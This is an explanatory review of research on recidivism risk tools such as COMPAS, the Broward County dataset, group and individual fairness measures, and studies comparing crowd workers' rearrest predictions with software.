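# Crowdsourced lay judgements of recidivism risk as fairness data for risk assessment tools

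## What do recidivism risk tools predict, and what would a fairness audit need from people?

Recidivism means committing a new crime after an earlier arrest or conviction. A recidivism risk tool, also called a risk assessment instrument, is a checklist or statistical model that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. Courts in the United States consult these scores when deciding whether to hold someone before trial, and prisons and parole boards use them to decide on supervision and release. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also asked members of the public to make the same predictions online, from short written descriptions of real defendants. Some studies only compare people's predictions with the software's, while others treat the answers as data about fairness, assuming that a participant who gives two defendants the same risk rating regards them as alike.

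Both uses depend on what the tools predict. The second also depends on what information a fairness audit (an outside check of whether a tool treats people fairly) would need beyond the tool's own records.

### Inputs, scores and where the tools are in use

Most tools use information a clerk can record, such as age, current charges and criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these tools and found that most use fairly old statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the two best-known American tools, uses nine factors. Their weights appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. The reviewers could identify only one real-world system built on modern machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

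The other well-known tool is COMPAS, a commercial product of the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2016 that COMPAS scores derive from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The company keeps the calculation secret. Scores run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Defendants also receive separate scores for violence and for failing to appear in court, but the general recidivism score is the relevant one here. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, it predicts a new misdemeanor or felony within two years.

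None of these tools predicts very well. Their performance is often measured by AUC, the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person with a new arrest as riskier than a randomly chosen person without one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

They are nonetheless widely used in 2026. *Risk Assessment Landscape*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, maps their use in pretrial, jail, prison, release, parole and probation decisions. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page lists validation studies that the state's courts have published on four pretrial tools. University of New Mexico researchers carried out a statewide validation of the PSA in 2025, and TechShare's *Public Safety Assessment* page describes how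 the PSA is included in the software that Texas magistrates use for release decisions. The First Step Act of 2018 requires federal prisons to assess recidivism risk, which they do with a tool called PATTERN. The Act also requires the Justice Department to review and validate PATTERN every year, and the National Institute of Justice has hired outside consultants to do this. *Federal Prisons* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the federal system still needed improvements.

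Some prediction systems for prisons predict outcomes other than recidivism. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) describes a pilot, with a start date of 1 December 2026, to predict violence among people already in custody.

### The Broward County data

The public argument about COMPAS rests largely on one dataset, and so do the studies of lay judgement that later sections examine. Fairness researchers also use it widely. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the datasets used in that field and found that COMPAS was the second most popular, with 81 articles.

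*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court records running to April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. To analyse COMPAS's errors, the reporters dropped everyone with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 defendants. The file on these defendants has 53 columns, by Downey's count in *Predicting Crime*, including age, sex, race, criminal history and the COMPAS scores.

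The most important column records whether the person was arrested again within two years. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations or arrests for missing a court date. By this definition, 3,251 of the 7,214 defendants reoffended, a base rate of 45%.

The 45% figure describes the file better than it describes the county. Fabris and colleagues report that recidivism rates in the file vary spuriously with time, citing *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), which re-examined how ProPublica put the file together. They add that the file lacks several factors that COMPAS uses and does not clearly show who stayed in jail before trial and who was released.

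A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because people commit crimes without getting caught and police arrest people who did nothing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) note in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that reliable numbers exist on who gets arrested, but not on who commits crimes. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, the same conduct will produce more arrests there. Every accuracy figure computed from the Broward data, for software or for people, therefore measures how well they predict rearrest.

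### Counting errors by group

A typical fairness audit counts mistakes separately for each group and relies mainly on three measures. The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had marked as high risk. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it had marked as low risk. Calibration here means that a given score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in every group.

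Here are some invented counts for a tool with only two scores, high and low.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High score, new arrest | 45 | 30 |
| High score, no new arrest | 30 | 20 |
| Low score, new arrest | 5 | 10 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 20 | 40 |
| Base rate | 50 of 100 = 50% | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| Rearrest rate among high scores | 45 of 75 = 60% | 30 of 50 = 60% |
| Rearrest rate among low scores | 5 of 25 = 20% | 10 of 50 = 20% |
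| False positive rate | 30 of 50 = 60% | 20 of 60 = 33% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 = 10% | 10 of 40 = 25% |

This tool is perfectly calibrated between the groups. In both, 60% of people with a high score are rearrested, as are 20% of people with a low score. Yet among people who are not rearrested, members of group A are almost twice as likely as members of group B to have had a high score.

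ProPublica found much the same pattern in Broward County. Its reporters counted medium and high COMPAS scores as predictions of rearrest. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of the black defendants had such a score, against 23% of the white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 48% of the white defendants had a low score, against 28% of the black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people.

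Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. What counts, the company argued, is whether a high score means the same thing for everyone, and by that standard COMPAS did well. ProPublica's own table bears this out, more or less: 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores had a new arrest. (The figure for everyone together is 61%, which ProPublica gave as the tool's rate of correct predictions. Counting the correct low scores as well, the same table yields an accuracy of about 65%. The difference matters when one compares COMPAS with people.)

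Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could not both get what they wanted. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of high-scoring people with a new arrest, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then, for any tool and any group,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV is the same in two groups but p is higher in one, the first factor on the right is larger for that group, so its false positive rate is higher, its false negative rate is higher, or both rates differ. In the Broward data, p is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff for "high risk" was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at that cutoff too.

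The invented table shows the same thing without algebra. In both groups, four in ten high scores are wrong. Group A has more high scores, 75 against 50, because more of its members have new arrests, so it also has more wrong ones, 30 against 20. It has fewer people without a new arrest, 50 against 60, so its false positive rate is higher, 60% against 33%. An auditor could shrink this gap by requiring more evidence before marking anyone in group A as high risk, but then "high" would mean something different in each group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

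The arithmetic holds whatever causes the gap in base rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to taking that gap at face value because it is a gap in arrests. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute part of the rancour to people using "fairness" to mean different things. Neither point is enough for an auditor to decide which measure should take priority. Chouldechova herself calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, which is one reason to ask people about it.

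### Similar people, similar scores

Group measures also don't show whether a tool treats two people in the same group sensibly relative to each other. If two members of group A, neither of whom has a new arrest, swapped scores, every rate in the table would stay the same, whether the two were nearly identical or completely different.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a requirement on individuals instead; later papers usually cite the conference version of 2012. Individual fairness, as researchers now call it, requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Formally, a decision procedure M gives each person x a set of probabilities Mx over the possible outcomes. A function d gives the distance between any two people for the purpose of the decision, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The procedure is fair if, for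 every pair,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

With only two outcomes, say detention and release, and the most common choice of D, the left side is just the difference between the two people's probabilities of detention. Writing h(x) for that probability, or for any risk score on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the form that an audit of a risk tool would use:

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Two defendants' scores may differ by at most a constant, L, times the distance between them. In the original version L is 1, so two defendants who are 0.1 apart could receive scores of 0.3 and 0.4, but not 0.3 and 0.7. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) also uses a simpler variant, in which any pair closer than a fixed distance counts as similar and their scores may differ by at most a set tolerance.

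A tool that gives everyone the same score passes this test, so passing doesn't show that a tool is useful. Dwork and colleagues therefore looked for the most useful procedure among those that pass. An auditor has an easier job and only needs to check an existing tool for pairs that fail the test, a use that Dwork and colleagues also mention.

The auditor has h, since the scores are in the file, but still needs d, a similarity metric that gives the distance between any two defendants. The recorded features don't determine d, because nothing in them fixes how many years of age should weigh as much as one prior felony. If d were just the gap between two COMPAS scores, COMPAS would pass by construction. Setting each distance by hand is impractical, because 7,214 defendants make about 26 million pairs.

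Comparisons between people from different groups are the hardest and the most necessary. Shah points out that if the rule only compares people within their own community, a tool could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 and still satisfy it. Dwork and colleagues thought machine learning could help build distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups might need human insight. They imagined a regulator imposing the metric, or a civil rights organisation proposing it, with the result open to public debate. They counted justifying the metric's availability among the most challenging parts of their framework. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) still named the source of the metric as one of the main obstacles to adopting individual fairness.

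### What lay people might supply

A lay judgement is an answer to a question about a defendant from someone with no professional role in criminal justice. Usually the participant reads a vignette, a short description of the defendant's age, sex, charge and record, and then answers a question or two. Researchers mostly recruit participants through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, websites where people do small tasks for pay, and can restrict who takes part.

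The answers can serve three purposes. One is to provide a human benchmark for accuracy. In 2018, Dressel and Farid asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict recidivism for a subset of the Broward defendants and concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than the workers' predictions. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) later examined that claim more closely. A benchmark can help show whether a court gains anything by using the tool, but it does not give an auditor a distance.

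A fairness audit might use people's risk ratings to infer which defendants they consider similar. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) had participants rate, on a five-point scale, how likely each of 200 Broward defendants was to commit another crime within two years. They then fitted a distance under which defendants with similar ratings tend to be close together. One person's 200 ratings therefore give some information about all 19,900 pairs of defendants. The method also suits settings where past ratings exist but comparisons do not. However, no participant said that any two defendants were alike or deserved the same treatment. Wang and colleagues state that they assume the ratings encode people's fairness metric, and everything they infer about similarity depends on that assumption.

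The remaining option is to ask people directly how defendants should be treated. Jung and colleagues showed 43 people pairs of defendants from the same data. For each pair, a participant could require the same treatment for both, require that one do at least as well as the other (in either direction), or require nothing. They reasoned that people often cannot explain what they mean by fairness but can recognise it in a particular case. They did not try to recover d, and used the answers directly as constraints on a new model. Because distance is symmetric, d could not have represented a requirement that one defendant do at least as well as the other. Shah's studies on COMPAS profiles also include questions about tolerance, meaning how large a score gap between two people is acceptable. Direct questions avoid the need to infer views on fairness from judgements of risk, but they provide much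 less coverage, since each answer concerns only one of the 26 million pairs.

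## How accurately do crowd workers predict rearrest?

Most of the evidence goes back to one experiment, described in Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). Dressel was then a computer science undergraduate at Dartmouth College, where Farid was a computer scientist. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Dressel recalls that people arguing about COMPAS assumed its predictions were better than human ones, but that she could find no research proving it.

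The two drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in the Broward County data and wrote a vignette of a few sentences about each. It gave the defendant's age and sex, the current charge, whether it was a misdemeanor or a felony, and the numbers of earlier adult crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanors. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk read 50 vignettes each and answered yes or no to whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer they learned whether it was right and how accurate they had been so far. Twenty participants judged each defendant, so the experiment needed 400 participants and produced 20,000 answers. Another 400 participants read vignettes that also stated the defendant's race, which hardly affected accuracy.

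Individual participants in the first wave were right 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid used the majority of the 20 answers for each case, the pooled prediction was right for 67% of the defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the college's announcement of the study, calls these two results statistically the same, although the participants had seven facts about each defendant and COMPAS had 137. A simple formula using only age and the number of earlier offences also came close to COMPAS.

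None of these scores is high. About 48% of the 1,000 defendants were rearrested, so a person who answered "no" every time would have been right for about 52% of them.

### Why twenty answers beat one

Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the same answers and found that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. Bansak takes this as a warning against relying on any one person. But some of the spread is surely luck. With 50 cases each, 400 people with the same true accuracy of 62% would still score from about 42% to 82%.

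Majority voting reduces this kind of noise because people who didn't make a particular mistake can outvote someone who did. Suppose three people each have a 62% chance of being right about a defendant, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.62³, or 24%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.62² × 0.38, or 44%. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time. With 20 such people, and a coin toss to settle ties, the majority is right 86% of the time.

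Dressel and Farid's groups of 20 reached only 67% accuracy, about what a group of three should reach if its members' mistakes were independent, so the participants' mistakes were evidently far from independent. Everyone judging a defendant read the same few facts and tended to draw the same conclusion. Most of a group would therefore have wrongly predicted rearrest for a young man with a long record who then stayed out of trouble. Adding participants can't fix this, because they would have only the same vignette to judge from.

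Pooled opinions are often more accurate than individual ones in other fields too, as Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues note in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*. Earlier studies differed so much in method and size that it was hard to tell how general the pattern was, so the researchers collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas.

### Votes as probabilities

Under majority rule, a vote of 11 to 9 counts the same as 20 to 0. Bansak preserved this difference in agreement by treating the share of "yes" answers as the group's estimate of the probability of a new arrest, so 15 out of 20 became 75%. Bansak compared these estimates with two statistical models, but not with COMPAS itself. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The other used boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees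 in which each corrects the errors of those before it. Both models used the same seven facts as the participants.

The groups did fairly well on the measures that Dressel and Farid had used, with an accuracy of 67.0% and an AUC of 0.709. Whether the models did significantly better depended on how Bansak modelled chance. The groups' results fell within the models' 95% intervals when each of 1,000 repetitions drew a new set of test defendants, but below them when the test defendants stayed the same and only the training data varied.

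The larger change came with measures that judge the probabilities themselves. Bansak's main one was the Brier score,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the estimated probability for defendant i, and yᵢ is 1 if that defendant had a new arrest and 0 if not. Lower is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can expect their best result by reporting the probability they really believe. Accuracy lacks this property, since an estimate of 51% and one of 99% earn the same credit. The groups scored 0.240, significantly worse than either model. For comparison, someone who ignored the vignettes and gave every defendant a 48% chance would score 0.48 × 0.52, or 0.250. A second proper rule, the logarithmic score, also favoured the models.

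Bansak also sorted the estimates into ten bins and checked what share of the defendants in each bin were rearrested. The groups' estimates were further off than the models' in most bins, and a higher bin did not always have a higher rearrest rate. Too many of the groups' estimates were close to 0% or 100%, which Bansak reads as overconfidence.

The yes-or-no question could produce the same pattern without any overconfidence. If 20 people all think a defendant has a 60% chance of a new arrest, all 20 answer "yes" and the vote share is 100%, though none of them felt sure. Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented vote shares as probabilities. The reanalysis is good evidence that vote shares make poor probabilities, but weak evidence about what the participants believed. For the same reason, vote shares are a poor measure of how far apart two defendants are in risk.

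### Objections from the people who build risk tools

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues published the sharpest reply, *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, in September 2018. The eight authors state that none of them has ties to COMPAS or its maker, but they had a professional stake in the dispute. They say that several of them have spent much of their careers developing and studying risk assessment. Four worked at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, and the reference list includes two papers on the development of pretrial risk tools with Lowenkamp as first author.

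Holsinger and colleagues point out that COMPAS was more accurate than individual participants, at 65% to 62%, and that the difference was statistically significant. Dressel and Farid had called the participants' accuracy "just barely" lower. Since a judge normally decides alone, individual accuracy is arguably the right comparison for the tool. Holsinger and colleagues also imply that comparing seven facts with 137 is misleading, because COMPAS collects many facts about a person's changeable circumstances but relatively few of them affect its risk score.

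Their main complaint is that the design "loaded the deck" in the participants' favour. Nearly everything in the vignettes was a known predictor of rearrest, whereas judges and probation officers have to deal with victim statements, family circumstances, finances, mental health and much else, a lot of it irrelevant or misleading. Earlier research had found that picking out the relevant factors for people makes their predictions more accurate. The critics also argue that the feedback gave participants the equivalent of years of experience, and that they would probably have done much worse without it.

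Holsinger and colleagues compare the procedure to overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training cases and so performs better on them than on new ones. The comparison doesn't really fit, because participants predicted each outcome before learning it. But they did learn as they went, and the proposed remedy, a test without feedback, was sensible.

Holsinger and colleagues also doubt that all the participants were laypeople. The job's title was "Predicting Crime" and its keywords included "criminal justice", which may have attracted people with some training, and Dressel and Farid did not ask about participants' training. A bonus for high accuracy might have led others to look up the best predictors online. Both are possible, but Holsinger and colleagues present no evidence that either happened.

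### Testing the objections on four datasets

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) directly tested the effects of feedback and of extra information. Two of its four authors had links to the dispute. Skeem had commented on drafts of the rejoinder, and Goel had advised Bansak. Two of the paper's datasets came from earlier studies by researchers who co-wrote the rejoinder.

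Lin and colleagues recruited 645 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom judged 50 defendants, giving 32,250 answers. As in the original experiment, participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and the researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who failed an attention check. This time, however, participants gave probabilities. They first chose one of six ranges, from almost certainly not arrested to almost certainly arrested, and then one of five values within it. They could not choose exactly 50%, so the researchers could convert every estimate into a yes or a no. All participants were told the base rate, and some were randomly assigned to receive feedback as well.

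Two of the four datasets used Dressel and Farid's 1,000 Broward defendants. In one, participants predicted any new arrest, which 48% of the defendants had. In the other, they predicted an arrest for a violent crime, which 11% had. The remaining two datasets came from studies of the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a risk tool that rates people on ten factors, including criminal history, antisocial friends and substance use. One covered 311 people under supervision in a midwestern state, 29% of whom had a new arrest. The other covered 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern state, 9% of whom went back to prison or jail.

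The table gives accuracy for the Broward defendants. Lin and colleagues fitted the regression to the other 6,214 people in the file, using the facts in the vignettes.

| | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | New arrest for violence (base rate 11%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting "no" every time | 52% | 89% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback, last 10 answers | 64% | 83% |
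| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression | 68% | 89% |

The original result replicated on the original task. Participants with feedback did about as well as COMPAS, and those without it were only two percentage points less accurate. For violent crime, COMPAS was more accurate than participants by 6 points when they had feedback and by 29 when they didn't. Participants also did worse than the tool and the regression in both LSI-R datasets, especially without feedback.

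### Accuracy when few people reoffend

The 89% for COMPAS is no better than the top row of the table, even though it is much higher than 60%. Someone who predicts that nobody will be arrested for violence is right about 890 of the 1,000 defendants and misses all 110 who are. Accuracy counts every correct prediction equally, so when most people are not rearrested, nearly all of the score comes from correctly predicting no rearrest.

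According to Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, a prediction that nobody will commit a violent offence would be wrong only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the group. It would still be useless to a court that wants to know which people pose the greatest risk, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

A score of 60% on this task means 400 wrong answers in every 1,000. At most 110 of those can be violent reoffenders whom participants missed, so at least 290 must be false alarms. Lin and colleagues found that participants consistently overestimated risk in all three datasets with lower base rates, even though the instructions repeatedly told them the base rate.

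AUC measures how well a participant ranks defendants by risk, so it does not penalize estimates that are too high but in the right order. Suppose three defendants have true chances of rearrest of 5%, 15% and 25%, and a participant estimates 55%, 65% and 75%. With a cutoff of 50%, the participant predicts rearrest for all three, and most of those predictions will be wrong. But the participant's AUC is the same as if they had given the true figures, because the order is the same. Predicting "no" for everyone doesn't rank the defendants, so it gives an AUC of 0.5 if ties count as half.

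Measured by AUC, the participants did better than their accuracy suggests. Given short vignettes and no feedback, they ranked people about as well as a regression with the same facts, though not as well as the LSI-R. These AUCs are averages of individual participants' scores, so they are not comparable to the 0.709 in Bansak's reanalysis, which is for groups of 20. Much of the participants' trouble with low base rates therefore came from the overall level of their estimates, not from how they ranked people. That error would be serious for a court that detained everyone above a fixed threshold, but it may matter less for a similarity metric, because rating everyone 40 points too high doesn't change the distance between any two defendants.

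### What feedback teaches

Feedback made the most difference where base rates were low. The base rate for violent arrests was 11%, so a participant predicting them would see only five or six in 50 vignettes. Someone who kept answering "yes" would be wrong about nine times in ten and would soon notice. Reading the base rate evidently did not have this effect. Psychologists call the tendency to disregard such figures base-rate neglect, and earlier research had found that people take base rates into account more readily when they experience them case by case. Over the session, participants with feedback became less likely to predict a new arrest than those without it, and their accuracy rose. Lin and colleagues therefore counted only the last ten answers from participants with feedback.

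There was much less for feedback to correct on the original task because arrests and non-arrests were almost evenly balanced, so a participant with no strong leaning either way already predicted rearrest at about the right rate. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider Dressel and Farid's result likely an artefact of study design because participants received immediate feedback. They are right that people without feedback have done considerably worse in later studies, but Lin and colleagues' participants still reached 62% accuracy without it on the same defendants and the same outcome. The near-even base rate and the short list of relevant facts seem to explain more of the original result than the feedback does.

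Dressel and Farid did not accept that feedback made their experiment unrealistic. In an interview for Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argued that judges, prosecutors and probation officers learn a lot about people over the years, and that online participants lack this knowledge. But a judge may never learn what happened to the people he or she sentenced or released. Lin and colleagues use psychology's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where people see the results of their predictions promptly, and "wicked" ones, where they see them late or never. Courts are mostly wicked. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' own risk estimates and later tell them the outcomes. They expect this to correct a tendency to overpredict, but think it could be harder to improve how judges rank people by risk.

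Feedback also makes the answers weaker evidence of what people consider fair. Participants who adjust to it learn the pattern of arrests in Broward County, including whatever part of that pattern reflects where the police patrol. By the fiftieth vignette, their answers reflect both their own views and the arrest patterns they have learned from the dataset.

### What people do with more information

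Lin and colleagues used the LSI-R datasets to vary how much participants knew. Some participants read a short vignette with age, sex and the number of past arrests. Others read an enriched vignette with age, sex and a sentence on each of the ten LSI-R factors, in random order. One sentence might describe a drinking problem that interfered with the person's work.

The extra detail barely changed the accuracy of the participants or the regression. Hardly anyone in these datasets had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was almost always "no", even with the extra detail. Accuracy was therefore too coarse a measure to show the benefit. The extra detail did improve the regression's ranking of people by risk, but it improved the participants' ranking little or not at all.

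Lin and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agency that can supervise only half of its caseload and wants to choose the riskier half. A random choice would include 50% of the people who go on to reoffend. In the southwestern dataset, participants worked from enriched vignettes without feedback, and the half they ranked as riskiest included 58% of reoffenders, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the regression. With 1,954 people and a base rate of 9%, that is roughly 102 reoffenders for the participants, 130 for the LSI-R and 141 for the regression. The results were closer together in the midwestern dataset, at 57%, 62% and 66%, respectively.

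Every sentence added to the enriched vignettes was relevant to risk and consistent with the others, so the vignettes contained no noise in the usual sense. Participants did about as well with the extra sentences as without them. Slobogin nevertheless calls the enriched vignettes "noisier" and concludes that judges, who face considerable noise in every case, would probably do much worse alone than with valid expert evidence. (He also says the original experiment had 20 participants, but that was the number per defendant.) Goel told Scientific American that he had suspected the additional facts might distract people, but they did not. The experiment therefore does not test Holsinger and colleagues' argument about the clutter of real case files, and Lin and colleagues themselves call for studies that include irrelevant and distracting material.

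### The limits of a vignette

As Holsinger and colleagues complained, there was already a large literature on the question Dressel asked. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces it to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied 1,000 men who came before the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess scored each man on 21 factors, giving one point for each favourable one. Two prison psychiatrists judged the same men. One psychiatrist's predictions that a man would violate parole were right 30% of the time, and the other's were right 51% of the time. Burgess's method was also right 51% of the time when it predicted a violation, and it was slightly better than both psychiatrists at identifying men who would keep to their parole. It also made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

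Later comparisons mostly gave similar results. Recht cites a review from 2000 of 136 predictions, many of them outside criminal justice. Statistical or other mechanical rules were more accurate than human experts by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, and the two were within about five points of each other in 48%. Human experts were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%.

Recht argues that this is close to inevitable when the score is an average. If 60% of the defendants with exactly the same recorded facts are arrested again, predicting an arrest for all of them is right 60% of the time, and nobody who sees only those facts can expect to do better. An ideal rule would make the best prediction for each such group, and a person could beat its average accuracy only by knowing something that the record leaves out. Recht borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl,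 in which a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week. Someone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction than someone who has only the record of past Fridays.

Vignettes spare crowd workers the clutter of a real case, but they also leave out unusual facts, such as a broken leg, which might be a human judge's main advantage over a formula. The groups of 20 and the regression agree so closely that 67% or 68% is perhaps near the highest accuracy anyone can reach from the facts in the Broward vignettes. Results from Pennsylvania are at least compatible with this. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which 531 laypeople on Mechanical Turk each judged 40 people sentenced in that state. The experiment's model was trained on 70% of a file of more than 110,000 profiles to predict rearrest over three years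 from age, sex, race, charges and criminal history. It was right in 67% of the selected cases.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses the 20,000 answers from Dressel and Farid's wave that omitted defendants' race to study how to combine human and software predictions. Its software is a small regression with two inputs, age and earlier adult crimes, chosen on the grounds that such sparse models do well on these defendants.

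Dressel sees the low limit on accuracy as an argument against the tools. She told Scientific American that courts should expect more than 65% to 70% accuracy when the result may keep someone in jail for weeks before trial. Crowd workers' predictions cannot show whether judges do better, and the field studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review have conflicting results. In one simulation of bail decisions, a machine-learning model could have cut pretrial crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% compared with the judges' actual choices. In a study of cash bail decisions, the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than the judges did on their own.

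## Where do lay judgements and risk tools disagree, and does race matter?

Groups of online participants are about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward defendants, but the two could be right about different people. If participants did well mainly where COMPAS failed, their answers would contain information that COMPAS lacks. Tan and colleagues looked for such information in the answers that Dressel and Farid had collected.

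### Who is right when they differ

Tan and colleagues turned each group's answers into a human risk score on roughly the same scale as COMPAS. They counted the "yes" answers among the 20 participants who judged a defendant and divided by two, so 14 predictions of a new crime became a score of 7. They did this separately for participants who knew the defendant's race and those who didn't. On average, 80% of a group gave the same answer about a defendant, though about half would agree on a yes-or-no question by chance.

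The two human scores correlated at 0.93 with each other, but at only about 0.52 with COMPAS. If a score of 5 or more counts as a prediction of rearrest, the 1,000 defendants divide as follows.

| Whose prediction was right? | Share of defendants |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 49.0% |
| COMPAS only | 16.2% |
| The group only | 15.9% |
| Neither | 18.9% |

COMPAS and the groups each correctly predicted the outcomes for 65% of these defendants. Someone who always knew which prediction to trust would have been correct for 81%, so combining them could have improved accuracy considerably.

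The COMPAS score and the group's score both depend mostly on the number of earlier crimes, and then on age. The easy cases, which both predicted correctly, were at the extremes. Defendants correctly predicted to be arrested again had an average of 7.9 earlier crimes and an average age of 30. Those correctly predicted not to be arrested again had an average of 0.34 earlier crimes and an average age of 41.

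Participants and COMPAS disagreed about people in between. Participants gave more weight than COMPAS to earlier crimes and to whether the current charge was a felony, and about the same weight to age. Defendants with a high COMPAS score and a low human score typically had no earlier crimes and were between 24 and 48. Those with a low COMPAS score and a high human score typically had two to five earlier crimes and were over 32. (One sentence in the paper puts their age below 32.5, but the main table and appendix both put it above.) Participants seem to have treated a clean record as a sign of lower risk than COMPAS did, and a short record as a sign of higher risk.

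### Why combining them barely helped

A model that combines COMPAS scores with human judgements has to identify which is right when they disagree, not just what kind of defendant they disagree about. Tan and colleagues found little that would help with this. Among defendants with a high COMPAS score and a low human score, those with a new arrest looked much like those without one. The same was true among defendants with a low COMPAS score and a high human score.

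The researchers trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on the 32% of defendants about whom the scores disagreed. They repeated this for ten random splits of the data into training and test cases.

| Information used | AUC where the scores disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| COMPAS score alone | 0.49 |
| Recorded facts about the defendant | 0.52 |
| Human score alone, race hidden | 0.56 |
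| Recorded facts and human score | 0.59 |
| Best model with both scores | 0.60 |

The standard deviation was about 0.07 for the two best models, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The low figures for the single scores also count less against them than they would among all defendants, because this group includes only defendants about whom one score was right and the other wrong. Each score was right about half the time.

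Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small gain: arrests are a noisy measure of crime, the participants had no expertise, the vignettes may have contained too little information, and the sample was small. The vignettes seem the most basic problem. Participants' facts about each defendant all came from the file that the researchers used for their models, so people could add only general knowledge, such as what a particular charge usually involves. A model can't learn much of that knowledge from a few hundred cases, so it might explain the rise from 0.52 to 0.59 when the researchers added the human score to the recorded facts, but the margin of error is too wide to tell.

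### A second person as tiebreaker

Two papers from 2026 by largely the same team, *The hybrid confirmation tree* and *Beyond AI advice*, test a way of combining people and machines that doesn't require learning whom to trust. It has three steps:

1. A person and a machine each make a yes-or-no prediction, without influencing each other.
2. If the two predictions match, that is the final answer.
3. If they differ, a second person makes an independent prediction, which becomes the final answer.

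Suppose each person is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability q, and all their mistakes are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the machine are both right, or if one of them is right and the second person sides with that one:

P(right) = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp.

If p is 62% and q is 67%, about the levels in the rearrest studies, the three terms are 41.5%, 12.7% and 15.8%. They add up to 70%, which is better than the person or the machine alone.

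The real results fell short of this. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applies the rule to Dressel and Farid's participants and uses the small regression on age and earlier adult crimes as the machine. The rule was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 44% fewer human answers, but the regression alone was more accurate than the rule.

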